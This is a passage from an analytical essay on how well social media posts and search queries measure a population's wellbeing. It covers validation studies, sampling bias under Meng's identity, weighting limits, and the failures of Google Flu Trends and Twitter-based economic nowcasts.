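Averaged over 30 countries, the loadings on the Twitter factor were .99 for happiness, .95 for life satisfaction, .92 for inner peace, -.98 for anxiety and almost exactly -1 for depression. The survey's three indicators also formed a reasonable factor, with loadings of .96 for life satisfaction, .73 for people's sense of choice and control over their lives, and .68 for happiness. But the two factors correlated at only .25, with a 95% confidence interval from -.08 to .58.

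The near-perfect agreement among the five Twitter indicators doesn't show that they are accurate, because all five come from the same posts, on the same platform, through the same language model. One complaint about sleepless nights can lower several of them at once. If people in one country complain in public more than people elsewhere, or if the model misreads their language, all five indicators will shift together and agree as closely as before. *Religious expression and well-being across countries and regions* (Iacus, Porro and Qi, 2026) acknowledges that a common platform and modeling process may make its indicators vary together, and that using the same labels in different languages doesn't ensure that they mean the same thing.

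The agreement may even be a bad sign, because the index may be measuring how positive people's posts are in general. The survey loadings imply a correlation of about .65 between a country's happiness and its life satisfaction, so people report the two as related but distinct. The Twitter loadings imply a correlation of .94, so on this evidence the index hardly distinguishes happy countries from satisfied ones.

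Iacus and colleagues defend the index by arguing that the two factors differ in content, since the survey factor includes choice and control, while the Twitter factor includes anxiety, depression and inner peace. This difference probably explains little of the gap. The Twitter indicators are so nearly interchangeable that removing three of them would hardly change the ranking of countries, and life satisfaction, which both factors include, dominates the survey factor. They also argue that near-perfect agreement would have been surprising, because answering a questionnaire and posting in public are different acts. That is fair, but it is a reason not to treat the index as a substitute for the survey.

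The scores agreed better with surveys on religion. A Twitter factor built from posts about belief in God, the afterlife and religious comfort correlated with a similar survey factor at .58, with an interval from .39 to .77. This is probably because people who write about God often state the belief that the survey measures, whereas few people use a tweet to evaluate their life as a whole. For physical health, the researchers compared the scores with the European Social Survey in 32 countries. The correlation was .50 when they averaged the years for each country and .23 when they kept the years separate.

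None of these estimates is precise. Leaving out one country at a time gave correlations for mental wellbeing from .19 to .41, and the interval for mental wellbeing overlaps the one for religion. Thirty countries are too few to tell whether the true correlation for mental wellbeing is sizable or zero.

### Over time

Facebook's index was an early candidate for tracking a population's well-being from day to day. Its peaks on holidays were weak evidence that it measured well-being. *Can Well-Being be Measured Using Facebook Status Updates?* compared the index with the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which an average of 34 users completed each day for a year, and found a slightly negative correlation that was not statistically significant.

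Kjell and colleagues report that the frequency of negative words correlated positively with life satisfaction, at .13 across days, .37 across weeks and .72 across months. Positive words showed no significant correlation. Taken at face value, these results mean that users were more satisfied with their lives in the months when they wrote more negative words, even though Kramer had found that happier individuals used fewer of them.

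This result calls for some caution. An average of 34 people answered each day, and they were different people each time, so the daily score can change when nobody's life has. Averaging by month gives about 1,000 answers each time and removes much of this noise, but it leaves only 12 points in a year. Two series that both happen to drift upward over a year can easily have a correlation of .72. The study does show that nobody should have used the index to track life satisfaction. Its conclusion that the index doesn't measure mood either is less certain, because the researchers checked it only against a life satisfaction scale.

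Later studies compared text with reported mood and found much closer agreement. Pellert, Metzler and colleagues (2021), in *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions*, worked with *Der Standard*, an Austrian newspaper that asked its online readers whether they had a good or bad feeling about the previous day. Readers answered 268,128 times over 20 days in November 2020. The researchers scored posts in the newspaper's forum with a combination of a word list and a language model, after removing "love", "good", "lol" and a few other words known to be associated with lower wellbeing. The daily score correlated at .93 with the share of answers that reported a good feeling.

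A score can track the level of reported mood closely just because both drift in the same direction, so Pellert and colleagues also compared changes from one day to the next. Changes in the forum score explained 70% of the variance in changes in reported mood. Few other validation studies have made this comparison.

The researchers then repeated the analysis with tweets from Austria, having published their plan in advance, and found a correlation of .63. The correlation rose to .90 when they compared each day's survey with the next day's tweets. But they noticed this delay only after looking at the data, so .63 is the fairer estimate.

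The study's .93 is higher than a government could expect from a permanent system, for several reasons. Each text score was a three-day average, so the 20 days contain only about seven separate periods, although the relationship remained strong under a method that allows for this overlap. The survey took place during a lockdown with infections rising, when the same news was affecting everybody. The survey respondents and the forum's users also read the same newspaper. The forum and Twitter scores later agreed with each other at .53 over 15 months, but there was no survey for most of that time, so this is again agreement between two text scores.

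A British study ran longer and used a more representative survey. In *Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large*, Garcia, Pellert and colleagues (2021) compared 1.5 billion British tweets with a weekly YouGov poll that asked about 2,000 people how they had been feeling. They registered their hypotheses at the end of October 2020 and used the following eight months to test whether the earlier correlations held. The table shows the results for word lists and for a classifier they added after registering the plan.

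| Feeling in the survey | Text method | June 2019 to October 2020 | November 2020 to June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | Word list | .69 | .67 |
| Sad | Classifier | .64 | .65 |
| Scared | Word list | .78 | .47 |
| Scared | Classifier | .79 | .30 |
| Happy | Word list | .30 | .04 |
| Happy | Classifier | .58 | .55 |

Sadness scores still tracked the survey well with either method. Positive words were again almost useless for measuring happiness, while the classifier kept a moderate correlation of .55, or 30% of the variance. The correlation for fear fell sharply, to .30. The earlier period includes the start of the pandemic, when fear jumped both in the survey and on Twitter, and one large shared jump can produce a high correlation by itself. Robustness checks that allowed for outliers still found a relationship in the data as a whole, but the later figure may be closer to that of an ordinary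 year.

Even that figure depended on a correction for gender. Men wrote 64% of the tweets whose author's gender the researchers could identify, so Garcia and colleagues weighted the averages for men and women equally. Without this step, the classifier's correlation with fear in the later period was .02. Both correlations have a wide margin of error because they are based on about 35 weeks of data.

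The researchers also counted tweets in which people named their own feeling, such as "I am sad", for all 12 feelings in the survey. Counts for being scared correlated with the survey at about .75, and those for frustration, stress and boredom also correlated fairly well. Counts for optimism and contentment hardly correlated with it at all. The correlation for loneliness was slightly negative, at -.12 with the gender correction and -.20 without it. On average, 18% of the people YouGov asked said they were lonely, but the researchers found only 183 tweets a week in which people said they were. A score built on such statements could completely miss a rise in loneliness.

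A correlation of .55 is similar to the agreement between election polls. Garcia and colleagues compared weekly US election polls with one another and found correlations of .66 for support for Joe Biden and .53 for support for Donald Trump. Respondents to polls in the same week answer nearly the same question, so these figures show how much sampling error alone can lower agreement, at least when the underlying opinion moves little.

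Twitter users differ from the population in many ways, so it is still surprising that their tweets track its mood. One explanation is that users write about other people's feelings as well as their own. "He", "she", "they" or a related pronoun appeared in 29% of tweets with anxious words, compared with 17% of other tweets. If users are writing about how their friends and relatives feel, the tweets may represent more people than those who post, but a tweet full of anxious words would be poor evidence of its author's mood.

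### What out-of-sample accuracy can establish

Critics of text scores often say that people present a flattering version of themselves online, that platform users are unrepresentative, and that bots distort the results. Kjell and colleagues answer that these biases "can be handled", because trained models predict survey results in counties they have never seen with an accuracy of more than .60. They argue that the models could not do this if the biases were overwhelming.

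This argument has considerable merit. A model trained on survey answers doesn't have to count cheerful words as signs of well-being, because it learns which answers usually accompany them. Perfect agreement isn't possible either, since surveys contain errors of their own. If Gallup's respondents varied as much as the Facebook users did, the average for a county with the median number of respondents, 692, would typically be off by about 0.08 steps. The standard deviation between counties was only 0.17, so part of the variation the tweets failed to predict was noise in the survey.

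But accuracy limits bias only loosely. A correlation of .62 leaves 62% of the variance unexplained, and survey noise probably accounts for less than half of that. Some biases also raise accuracy. If richer people write differently for reasons that have nothing to do with how they feel, a model that uses the difference will predict life satisfaction better, because people in richer counties are more satisfied.

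The defenders are mostly right about describing places. Someone who needs a rough estimate for a county without a survey can reasonably use a trained model if the county resembles those in the training data. It matters little whether the model relies on words about mortgages or joy. The estimates may still be unfair to particular communities. Jaidka and colleagues point out that Asian Americans tend to value calm feelings over excited ones, so scores that look for emotional language may underestimate their wellbeing. A good average correlation across counties could easily hide that error. The defenders' argument has little support across countries, where the only comparable test of mental wellbeing gave a correlation of .25.

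Testing a model on counties left out of its training doesn't show whether its scores can track change over time. Jaidka and colleagues came closest to testing this. They trained a model on tweets and surveys from 2012–2013 and applied it to tweets from 2015–2016 in 373 counties. Its predictions correlated with life satisfaction in the later period at .47, compared with .54 for a model trained on the later data. They reasonably conclude that the model remained accurate over time, but the counties' own survey results from 2012–2013 correlated with the later ones at .65. Assuming that no county had changed would therefore have given better predictions than either model, and the same holds for happiness, worry and sadness. These results don't show that tweets can detect change, though tweets could still be useful where there is no earlier survey.

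The evidence for monitoring a whole country's mood is stronger. In Britain, the classifier's happiness score helped predict the survey result even after accounting for the previous week's result, so it added some new information. Together with the findings on day-to-day changes in Austria, this makes it plausible that a well-built score can show when a nation becomes sadder or more cheerful, at least in turbulent periods. None of these studies has shown that a text score can track changes in how people judge their lives.

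Accuracy on counties left out of training is nearly irrelevant for a system that acts to raise the score. The trained models treat words like "taxes" as signs of satisfaction because satisfied counties use them more. If a city sent every household a confusing tax bill, residents would probably post more about taxes, and the model could then estimate that the city had become more satisfied. As with the blocked flu searches, the model's past accuracy would not help anyone foresee this error.

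## Whose welfare the text leaves out

A text score can miss a person's welfare because they are not online, because they are online but don't post publicly or reveal where they live, or because their posts leave out whatever is going badly. Better internet access would help with the first problem but not the other two.

### Who is absent

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet, which leaves 2 billion offline (ITU, 2026). The share online is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. It is also lower in the countryside than in cities (63% against 82%) and lower among women than men (74% against 79%). About two thirds of people in low-income countries therefore can't contribute any online text, although it seemed most useful for poor countries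 without recent surveys.

Many people online post nothing. According to Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), a summary of research by the UK's communications regulator, 89% of British adults online use social media, but only 49% of those users, or about 44% of adults online, post, share or comment. The share of users who did so in 2024 was 61%, but Ofcom changed its survey method in between, so the true fall may be smaller. Some of the people Ofcom interviewed had stopped posting, and others preferred posts that soon disappear, which are harder for researchers to collect.

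A score built from one platform covers even fewer people. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,022 American adults and found that 71% used Facebook. PRSA's *The Most Popular Social Media Sites; a New Role for TikTok Influencers* (2026) reports that the figure for X, formerly Twitter, was 21%. A small minority of users also write most of the posts. Social Media Today cites a 2019 Pew finding that 10% of Twitter's users produced about 80% of the tweets. An index that averages over posts would count members of that 10% about 36 times as much, on average, as other users. Posting is more lopsided on TikTok, where the most active quarter of users uploaded 98% of the videos (Gutelle, 2024).

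Researchers discard the posts they can't place on a map. Iacus and colleagues point out that posts with coordinates come disproportionately from cities. The 5.7 million Twitter users in the county study by Jaidka and colleagues were roughly 2% of Americans. They were mostly urban, younger than the population as a whole, and more likely to be Hispanic or African American. The study used only posts in English, so it left out anything residents wrote in Spanish or Chinese. Giorgi and colleagues warn that language-filtering software also makes mistakes with English dialects such as African American English, so it may exclude some of the people who speak them.

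Small children write nothing, and very old people write little. Most wellbeing surveys leave out small children too, so training a model on survey answers doesn't solve the problem. Gallup's respondents were also older and wealthier than the population, so the benchmark in the county study was itself skewed.

### Why more posts do not help

It is tempting to think that a billion posts must average out such problems. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows exactly when they don't. Suppose, generously, that a text score reveals the welfare of everyone who posts without any error. The difference between the posters' average and the whole population's average is then

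error = r × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that posts, σ is the standard deviation of welfare in the population, and r is the correlation, across the whole population, between welfare and a variable that is 1 for people who post and 0 for people who don't.

The formula is an identity, so it holds for any population and needs no assumptions about why people post. The posters' average minus the population's average equals the covariance between posting and welfare, divided by f. That covariance is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of the ones and zeros is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing that by f gives the middle term.

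The formula gives the correct error for the village of five. Four villagers post and stand on step 8 of the ladder, while the fifth never posts and stands on step 1. The true mean is 6.6 and the posters' mean is 8, so the error is 1.4. The posters are exactly the people on step 8, so r is 1. The middle term is √(0.2/0.8), or 0.5, and σ is 2.8. Their product is 1.4.

Real correlations are presumably much smaller, but so is the share of people who post. If f = 1% and r = .01, the middle term is √99, or about 9.95, so the error is 0.0995σ. A simple random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n, which equals this when n is about 101. One percent of the US population is more than three million people, and their posts would give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 101. The same is true in a city of a million, where 1% is 10,000 people.

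A correlation of .01 between posting and being satisfied is tiny by the usual standards of social science. A country split evenly between satisfied and dissatisfied people would have this correlation if 1.1% of the satisfied and 0.9% of the dissatisfied posted. But 55% of the posters would be satisfied, so the score would overstate satisfaction by five percentage points. On the ladder, answers from the Facebook users in the county study had a standard deviation of about 2.2 steps. With the same correlation and posting rate, the error would be 0.22 steps, which is more than the standard deviation of 0.17 steps between counties.

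Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. In a large, carefully run online survey, the correlation between intending to vote for Donald Trump and saying so was about −.005. At that level, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be only as informative as a random sample of about 400. The usual formula would give a margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point, when the appropriate margin was about five points. Meng warns that larger datasets with this kind of bias make people more confident in wrong conclusions.

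More posts from the same people don't reduce this error, because they leave f, the share of the population covered, unchanged. Adding people reduces it, but slowly. At 50% coverage and a correlation of .05, the data are still at most as informative as answers from 400 randomly chosen people. *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) notes that a sample of 99% of the population would have almost no error even with some bias in who took part, but stresses that data sets that are merely big get little protection against such bias.

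Surveys have the same problem, because people who agree to an interview may differ from people who refuse. But pollsters start from a random list, which tends to keep the correlation small, and a modest sample has a wide margin of error that may still include the true value. Tweets come from people who chose to post, with no random selection to limit the correlation. Researchers can't estimate the correlation from the posts alone, since everyone in the data has posted, so they need outside data on people who haven't. Polls can eventually be checked against an election result, but the best available check on a measure of welfare is a good survey.

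The identity applies to scores that average the welfare of posters, but only partly to models trained on survey results. If posters everywhere stood 0.22 steps above their neighbors, training would correct for the gap, because the model learns which survey average goes with which language. The ranking of counties would also be right. Training can't correct for a gap between posters and others that varies from place to place in ways that can't be detected from the language, or for one that changes after training.

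### What weighting can correct

Defenders of text scores reply that researchers know roughly who is missing and can weight the people who are present to compensate. Kjell and colleagues list this method, called post-stratification, as a remedy for the bias, and the county study offers some support. When Jaidka and colleagues weighted both the tweets and the Gallup interviews to match each county's age, gender, income and education, the correlations between language and reported wellbeing stayed within .10 of the originals. Imbalance in those four traits therefore doesn't explain why the word lists failed or why the trained models did better.

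Weighting can't correct for a group in which nobody wrote anything, because a weight only multiplies what somebody wrote. If no one over 85 in a county tweets, calculating that group's weight would mean dividing by zero. Researchers avoid this by using broader groups. The census figures that Giorgi and colleagues used put everyone over 65 in one bracket, so a 66-year-old who tweets about golf represents a 92-year-old in a nursing home. The figures also start at age 18, so the target population excludes children.

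Weighting also assumes that the members of a group who post resemble those who don't. If they don't, weighting can make the score less accurate. Suppose that people over 65 are 20% of a county and 5% of its Twitter users. Younger residents average step 7 whether or not they tweet. Older residents average step 6, but the few who tweet are unusually healthy and average step 8. The true mean is 6.8. The score is 7.05 without weights and 7.2 with the correct weights for age, because the weights quadruple the influence of the older users, who are unrepresentative of their age group.

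Posters and non-posters may not differ this much. Jaidka and colleagues cite a large study of women aged 53 to 70, in which regular social media users and other participants had very similar social and psychological profiles. But the women belonged to a long-running study of nurses, so the result may not hold for people who are poor or seriously ill. Many regular users also never post, so this is not a direct comparison of posters and non-posters.

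Meng extends the identity to weighted averages and finds that uneven weights, even good ones, enlarge the middle term. If 1% of people post and the weights' standard deviation equals their mean, the error grows by a factor of about 1.4 when the correlation stays the same. The weights must reduce the correlation by about 30% to keep the error from growing. This helps explain why simple weighting often made predictions worse until Giorgi and colleagues improved the method. Their version still covers only people who post, and it corrects only for traits that researchers can estimate.

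### Mentions and prevalence

Someone who posts every day may still never mention that they are lonely or in debt. The number of people who mention a problem is the number who have it multiplied by the share of them who choose to write about it, and a text score can't separate the two. For example, loneliness was common in the British survey, but few people admitted to it in tweets.

Giorgi and colleagues describe a study by Weeg and others that compared how often Twitter users mentioned 22 diseases with how common those diseases were. Mentions predicted prevalence nearly twice as well when the researchers used each disease's rate among Twitter users instead of its rate in the whole population. Much of the mismatch therefore came from differences between Twitter users and the whole population, rather than from what users chose to mention.

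People have reasons to keep quiet online, and these differ between groups. Ofcom found that 49% of British adults worried that their posts could cause them problems in the future, up from 43% a year earlier. Pew Research Center's *70% of U.S. social media users never or rarely post or share*, which covers posts about political and social issues, found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give fear of attack, or of having their posts used against them, as a major reason for staying silent. If such fears make Republicans post less about politics, a policy that hurt both parties' supporters equally would appear to hurt Democrats more.

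Text that leaves out most lonely people can still measure loneliness if the share who write about it stays constant, because a model can learn that one tweet stands for thousands of people. The measure becomes misleading when an action changes that share. Suppose 2,000 people in a city are depressed and 1% of them, or 20 people, write about it in a given month. The city then runs a campaign that encourages people to talk about depression and seek treatment. A year later, 1,500 people are depressed and 4% of them, or 60 people, write about it. Depression has fallen by a quarter, but the number of people mentioning it has tripled, so a system that tried to reduce mentions of depression would end the campaign.

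### People with no weight

Leaving some residents out of a description of a county introduces error, but the error may be small if their welfare tends to rise and fall with everyone else's. The omission matters more when a system acts on the score, because the score averages only the people who post and gives no weight to the welfare of anyone else.

Suppose a town has 800 residents who post online and 200, mostly old or ill, who don't. An AI system that manages the town's budget can leave it unchanged, expand the home care service, or close that service and spend the money on parks. The text score again perfectly measures the posters' welfare. All the figures are invented.

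| Choice | 800 who post | 200 who don't | Text score | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.80 |
| Expand home care | 6.1 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.08 |
| Close home care, improve parks | 6.2 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 5.56 |

The system would close the service, because that gives the highest score. The true mean would fall by 0.24, and the 200 people who were already worse off would lose two steps each. The system would make the same choice if they lost five. It would pass over expanding home care, the best option for the town as a whole, for a gain of a tenth of a step for people who post.

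Neither weighting the posts nor training a model on them solves the problem of people who don't post. Weighting gives more influence to posters who are demographically similar to those people, so the system would have a strong reason to please the few residents over 65 who tweet, but still no reason to help the housebound ones who don't. A trained model may estimate an average that includes everyone, but its estimate changes only when the posts change.

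In practice, the score often gives a little weight to people who don't post. A daughter who has to care for her father after his care service closes may write about how tired she is, which would lower the score slightly. The system would count the father's loss only to the extent that it shows in his daughter's posts. People without relatives who post would not count even that much. The system could learn by trial and error that cutting their services never lowers the score, without knowing who they were.

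## Nowcasts that worked and then failed

A text score that leaves many people out can still track a population's welfare if the relation between what posters write and how everyone is doing stays the same. Checking this requires comparing the score with surveys for years, and few wellbeing scores have been tested that long. Nowcasts of flu, unemployment and consumer confidence have longer records because official figures come out every week or month, and several of the best-known nowcasts stopped working.

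### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already collected weekly reports from doctors on the share of visits for flu-like illness, but took one to two weeks to publish them. Google's estimate of the same share came out about a day after the week ended.

The engineers began with weekly counts of the 50 million most common searches in the United States. They checked how closely each one, on its own, had followed the CDC's figures since 2003, and kept the best 45. They then treated the 45 as a single variable, their combined share of all searches, and fitted one equation:

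ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × ln(Q / (1 − Q))

Here P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches on the list, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. Both shares are small, so if b is 1, doubling Q roughly doubles the estimate of P, regardless of why people searched.

The estimates had an average correlation of .90 with the CDC's figures in the data used for fitting, and .97 in a later season that the engineers had set aside for testing. People sometimes describe the second figure as 97% accuracy, but estimates can correlate closely with the CDC's figures and still be consistently too high or too low.

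In the spring of 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1, caused the first flu pandemic in over forty years, and Flu Trends missed its first wave. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) found that Google's national estimates picked up about 3% of the extra visits that doctors reported. New York City had its worst flu epidemic of the decade that spring, but Google's estimates for the state barely changed.

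In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (2011), Cook, Conrad and colleagues at Google and the CDC report that 48% of the search volume in the model concerned complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, while only 8% concerned flu symptoms. During the pandemic, people searched for these complications less than expected given the amount of illness. Many people searched for "swine flu", but the model excluded those searches because they had not risen and fallen with flu in earlier seasons.

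Google released a new model in September 2009 that used about 160 search queries, most of them about symptoms. Its estimates for the first wave correlated at .95 with the CDC's figures, compared with .29 for the old model. But the engineers had used data from that wave to build the new model, so the .95 isn't evidence that it would have caught the outbreak at the time.

The new model followed the second wave closely that autumn. But its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011, and in early 2013 Google was reporting more than twice the CDC's figure. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* (Martin, Xu and Yasui, 2014) calculates that Google's peak for that winter was 74% too high and three weeks late. Three-week-old CDC figures were a better guide to current flu levels than Google's estimates. Google recalibrated the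 model in October 2013 and closed the service in 2015.

Correlations hid much of this, because an estimate that was exactly double the true figure every week would still correlate perfectly with it. Over the 2012–13 season, the new model shared 90% of its variance with the CDC's figures, although Olson and colleagues found that it had overstated the season's excess flu by a factor of 2.7. Cook and colleagues concluded that the old model had performed well during the pandemic, partly because its correlation with the CDC's figures from March to December 2009 was .91, even though it had missed the first wave and underestimated the second.

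The fit also got worse once each model went into use. The first model's estimates shared 91% of their variance with the CDC's national figures in the data used to build it, and 64% afterwards. For the second model, the share fell from 94% to 73%. In New York, the first model's share fell from 89% to 3%.

### Why the flu estimates went wrong

One explanation is overfitting. The engineers had about 43,000 candidate queries for every data point, so some queries were bound to match the flu figures by luck, or because they too peaked in winter. The engineers left out searches about high school basketball, which were among the 100 best matches, but less obvious cases may have stayed in. Testing the model on a later season didn't expose the problem, because that season's flu also came in winter.

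Overfitting explains the 2009 failure well, since flu arrived in spring and the winter queries stayed low. It explains the failure of 2011 to 2013 less well. By then the model included pandemic data, and queries that had matched by chance should have made the estimates erratic rather than consistently too high for two years.

The flu estimates had been too high since the summer of 2011, so news coverage of the bad winter of 2012–13 can't fully explain the overestimates. It may have contributed that winter, when searches surged, because healthy people search for flu when they read about it.

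Google had also changed its search engine. In June 2011 it announced that it was suggesting related searches to users, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Someone who typed "flu" might now click on a suggested search about flu treatments, which would add a second flu search without any more illness. The long run of overestimates began about two months after the first announcement, which fits this explanation. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, also rose and fell with the model's errors. This evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published the full list of queries and outsiders had to guess which ones the changes affected.

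A fourth explanation is that people search because others are searching. Ormerod, Nyman and Bentley (2014), in *Nowcasting economic and social data*, tested this with the Bass model, which marketing researchers use to study how new products spread. In this model, the chance that someone who has not yet searched will do so in a given week is

p + q × (share of eventual searchers who have already searched)

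The constant p represents independent interest, and q represents the influence of other people. Suppose p is 2% and q is 50%. At first, 2% of the people who have not yet searched do so each week, but once 40% have searched, the rate rises to 22%. Searches therefore climb to a peak and then fall, even if nobody's need for information has changed.

Ormerod and colleagues fitted this model to two flu seasons each from the United States, Germany, Belgium and Switzerland, one that Google had overestimated and one that it had seemed to estimate well. In all four countries, q was higher and p lower in the overestimated season. The three European failures were in 2008–09, before Google made the changes to its search engine described above, so those changes can't explain them.

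But eight seasons chosen with hindsight are weak evidence. Ormerod and colleagues judged accuracy from Google's charts, and the American season they classed as accurate was 2011–12, when Google's estimates were more than 50% too high. They also inferred people's motives from the shape of the search curve. But flu spreads from person to person, so sick people who each searched independently could produce much the same curve as people who copied one another.

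Many critics blame Google for leaving the model unchanged for too long. In *Some models are useful, but when?*, Hoffman, Salerno and colleagues (2025) asked when Google should have refitted it, using only information available at the time. Their method weighs the cost of a new model against the growing risk of trusting an old one, and the result depends on how much the owner dislikes each kind of uncertainty. With data up to mid-2008, the method favored something short of a full refit for almost every attitude to uncertainty. By mid-2011, it favored refitting for almost all of them. The researchers had to invent the costs and studied only the region around New York, but their method would have signaled the need for a refit more than a year before the worst errors.

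Hoffman and colleagues write that Google never refitted the model after 2009, but Google recalibrated it in October 2013. The recalibration supports their argument. In the part of the 2013–14 season that Martin and colleagues examined, the new estimates were within 10% of the CDC's figure in 8 of the 14 weeks with high flu activity. The previous model's estimates were that close in 2 of 29 such weeks.

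Failure to refit explains why the errors lasted, but something else must have started them. The most plausible account is that queries that had tracked winter as well as flu caused the miss in 2009, changes to the search engine probably raised the estimates from 2011, and news and imitation made the errors worse in the winter of 2012–13. The model's design made these errors harder to correct. Santillana (2014) objects that combining the queries into one variable ignores differences in how each of them behaves. If a new search feature doubled searches for flu treatments, the model could not reduce the weight of those searches alone.

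### Tweets about jobs

In 2010 Brendan O'Connor and three colleagues published an influential comparison of tweets with economic surveys. They collected tweets from 2008 and 2009 that contained the word "jobs" and counted a tweet as positive if it contained any word from a positive list, and as negative if it contained any from a negative list. Each day's score was the number of positive tweets divided by the number of negative ones. The score correlated at .79 with Gallup's index of economic confidence and at .64 with the University of Michigan's Index of Consumer Sentiment, which summarizes answers to five questions about people's finances and the economy.

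The relation seemed to hold through 2011, but the correlations after that were small and negative. In *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy*, Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues tried to find out why and, if possible, to recover the relation. They first repeated the original analysis with tweets from a different archive and found a correlation of .65, almost exactly the original result for the Michigan index.

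Conrad and colleagues first suspected that irrelevant tweets had hidden the relationship with consumer sentiment. The word "jobs" also appears in tweets about Apple co-founder Steve Jobs and the television show *Dirty Jobs*. The researchers trained an algorithm to sort the tweets, expecting those about the economy or people's own work to follow consumer sentiment best. But for 2008 and 2009, the correlation was .71 for job advertisements, .17 for news and politics, and −.23 for tweets about the writer's own job. Advertisements might reflect the state of the economy, but the researchers doubted this explanation because the correlation changed so much with small changes in method.

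The scoring method mattered just as much. Dividing the number of positive tweets by the number of negative ones gave the correlation of .65, but subtracting negative from positive tweets and dividing by the total gave .00. One score can rise while the other falls. If 20 of 100 tweets are positive and 10 are negative, the ratio is 2 and the difference is 10% of the total. If 4 of 100 are positive and 1 is negative the next day, the ratio rises to 4 while the difference falls to 3%.

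Both original correlations also depended on smoothing and lags. O'Connor and colleagues replaced each day's score with the average of the last 30 days. This reduces random variation but makes the scores for neighboring days almost identical, since they share 29 of 30 values. Two years of daily data then contain only about 24 separate 30-day periods, so a shared upward drift can easily produce a high correlation.

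A lag shifts one series in time relative to the other. The Gallup result came from comparing tweets with the survey 20 days later, and the Michigan result from comparing them with the survey 50 days later. There is no obvious reason why Twitter users should be three weeks ahead of one survey and seven weeks ahead of the other, though they might form opinions a few days before other people. Conrad and colleagues tried smoothing periods of up to 100 days and lags of up to 100 days in either direction, about 20,000 combinations. In general, the correlation grew as the smoothing increased and the tweets moved further ahead of the survey. A researcher who searches that many combinations for the highest correlation is likely to find an impressive one by luck.

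The researchers then kept the original settings and calculated the correlation separately for each year:

| 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | First half of 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .21 | .66 | −.03 | .54 | .02 | .28 | .41 |

The figures jump around from the start, whereas a gradual change in Twitter should have made them decline over time. The strong result for the first two years is due largely to 2009.

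As a last check, Conrad and colleagues counted how often the two series moved in the same direction, a measure that long-term trends affect much less. In 2008 and 2009 the series moved together 47% of the time from day to day and 52% from week to week, about as often as two unrelated series would. From month to month they moved together 70% of the time, in 16 of 23 changes, but this fell to 61% when the researchers started each month on the second day instead of the first.

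The daily comparison is a weak test because the Michigan survey interviews about 500 people a month, or roughly 17 a day, so most of its daily changes are noise that tweets could not predict. The results by year and by type of tweet are stronger evidence against the original relationship. Conrad and colleagues conclude that they have no evidence the relationship was more than chance, and they say the same of some of their own earlier work, which had found a correlation of .84 with one of the survey's questions.

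This failure differs from that of Flu Trends, whose queries were related to illness. A chance correlation can't be repaired, because there was never a signal to recover. Anyone relying on the score in 2010 would have had trouble telling the two cases apart, since both began with a high correlation and a plausible explanation.

### Michigan's job-loss index

Antenucci, Cafarella and colleagues (2014) at the University of Michigan built a more direct measure in *Using Social Media to Measure Labor Market Flows*. They counted tweets with phrases such as "lost my job" and combined the counts into an index of job loss. They compared the index with the weekly number of new claims for unemployment insurance, which the US government publishes a few days after each week ends.

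Professional forecasters also predict this number, and their average prediction, the consensus forecast, is hard to beat. The index predicted 15 to 20% of the variance in the consensus forecast's errors, so it contained information that the forecasters had missed. It also reflected events such as Hurricane Sandy and the government shutdown of 2013. The researchers put it online and updated it every week.

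According to Conrad and colleagues, the index closely tracked the official claims from 2011 until mid-2014, the year the original paper came out. The two then diverged and were still apart when Conrad and colleagues published their study in 2019.

Chance is a less convincing explanation here than for the "jobs" tweets, because someone who writes "I just lost my job" has usually lost a job. The fixed list of phrases is the more likely weakness. In *Can social media reliably estimate unemployment?*, Lee, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) tested a list of 75 such phrases modeled on the Michigan work. Of the tweets the list flagged, 93% were real disclosures of unemployment, but it found only 29% of all such disclosures. With so many missed, the count can change a great deal when people start to phrase their disclosures differently, even if unemployment doesn't change.

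The phrases were still useful years later. Lee and colleagues found that adding their phrase counts to a forecast based on official figures and the consensus reduced its error by 28.5% in 2020–2022. The 2014 failure may therefore have come from assuming that a given number of tweets always corresponds to the same number of claims, although the pandemic also made job losses unusually easy to detect.

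### Searches and suicide

Suicide is more closely related to welfare than flu or consumer confidence is, and official suicide figures often take many months to appear. Several studies had found that national suicide rates rose and fell with the volume of related Google searches, with correlations in the United States as high as .70. If that held up, health services could have used searches as an early warning.

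Tran, Andel and colleagues (2017), in *Low validity of Google Trends for behavioral forecasting of national suicide rates*, suspected that many of these results came from shared patterns over time. Suicides and searches both vary with the seasons, for example. The researchers removed such patterns by a method called prewhitening, which has three steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts each month's search volume from earlier months, including the same month a year before where the data show a yearly pattern.
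2. Apply the same model to the suicide rate.
3. Compare what is left of the two series, which are the parts that their usual patterns don't predict.

Searches contain useful information if an unexpected rise in them tends to come before an unexpected rise in suicides. Tran and colleagues looked for this pattern in the United States, Germany, Austria and Switzerland, with data from 2004 to 2010 or 2012. They examined several age groups and every lag up to three months in either direction, which produced 1,043 correlations. Half were smaller than .09. About 8% were statistically significant, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

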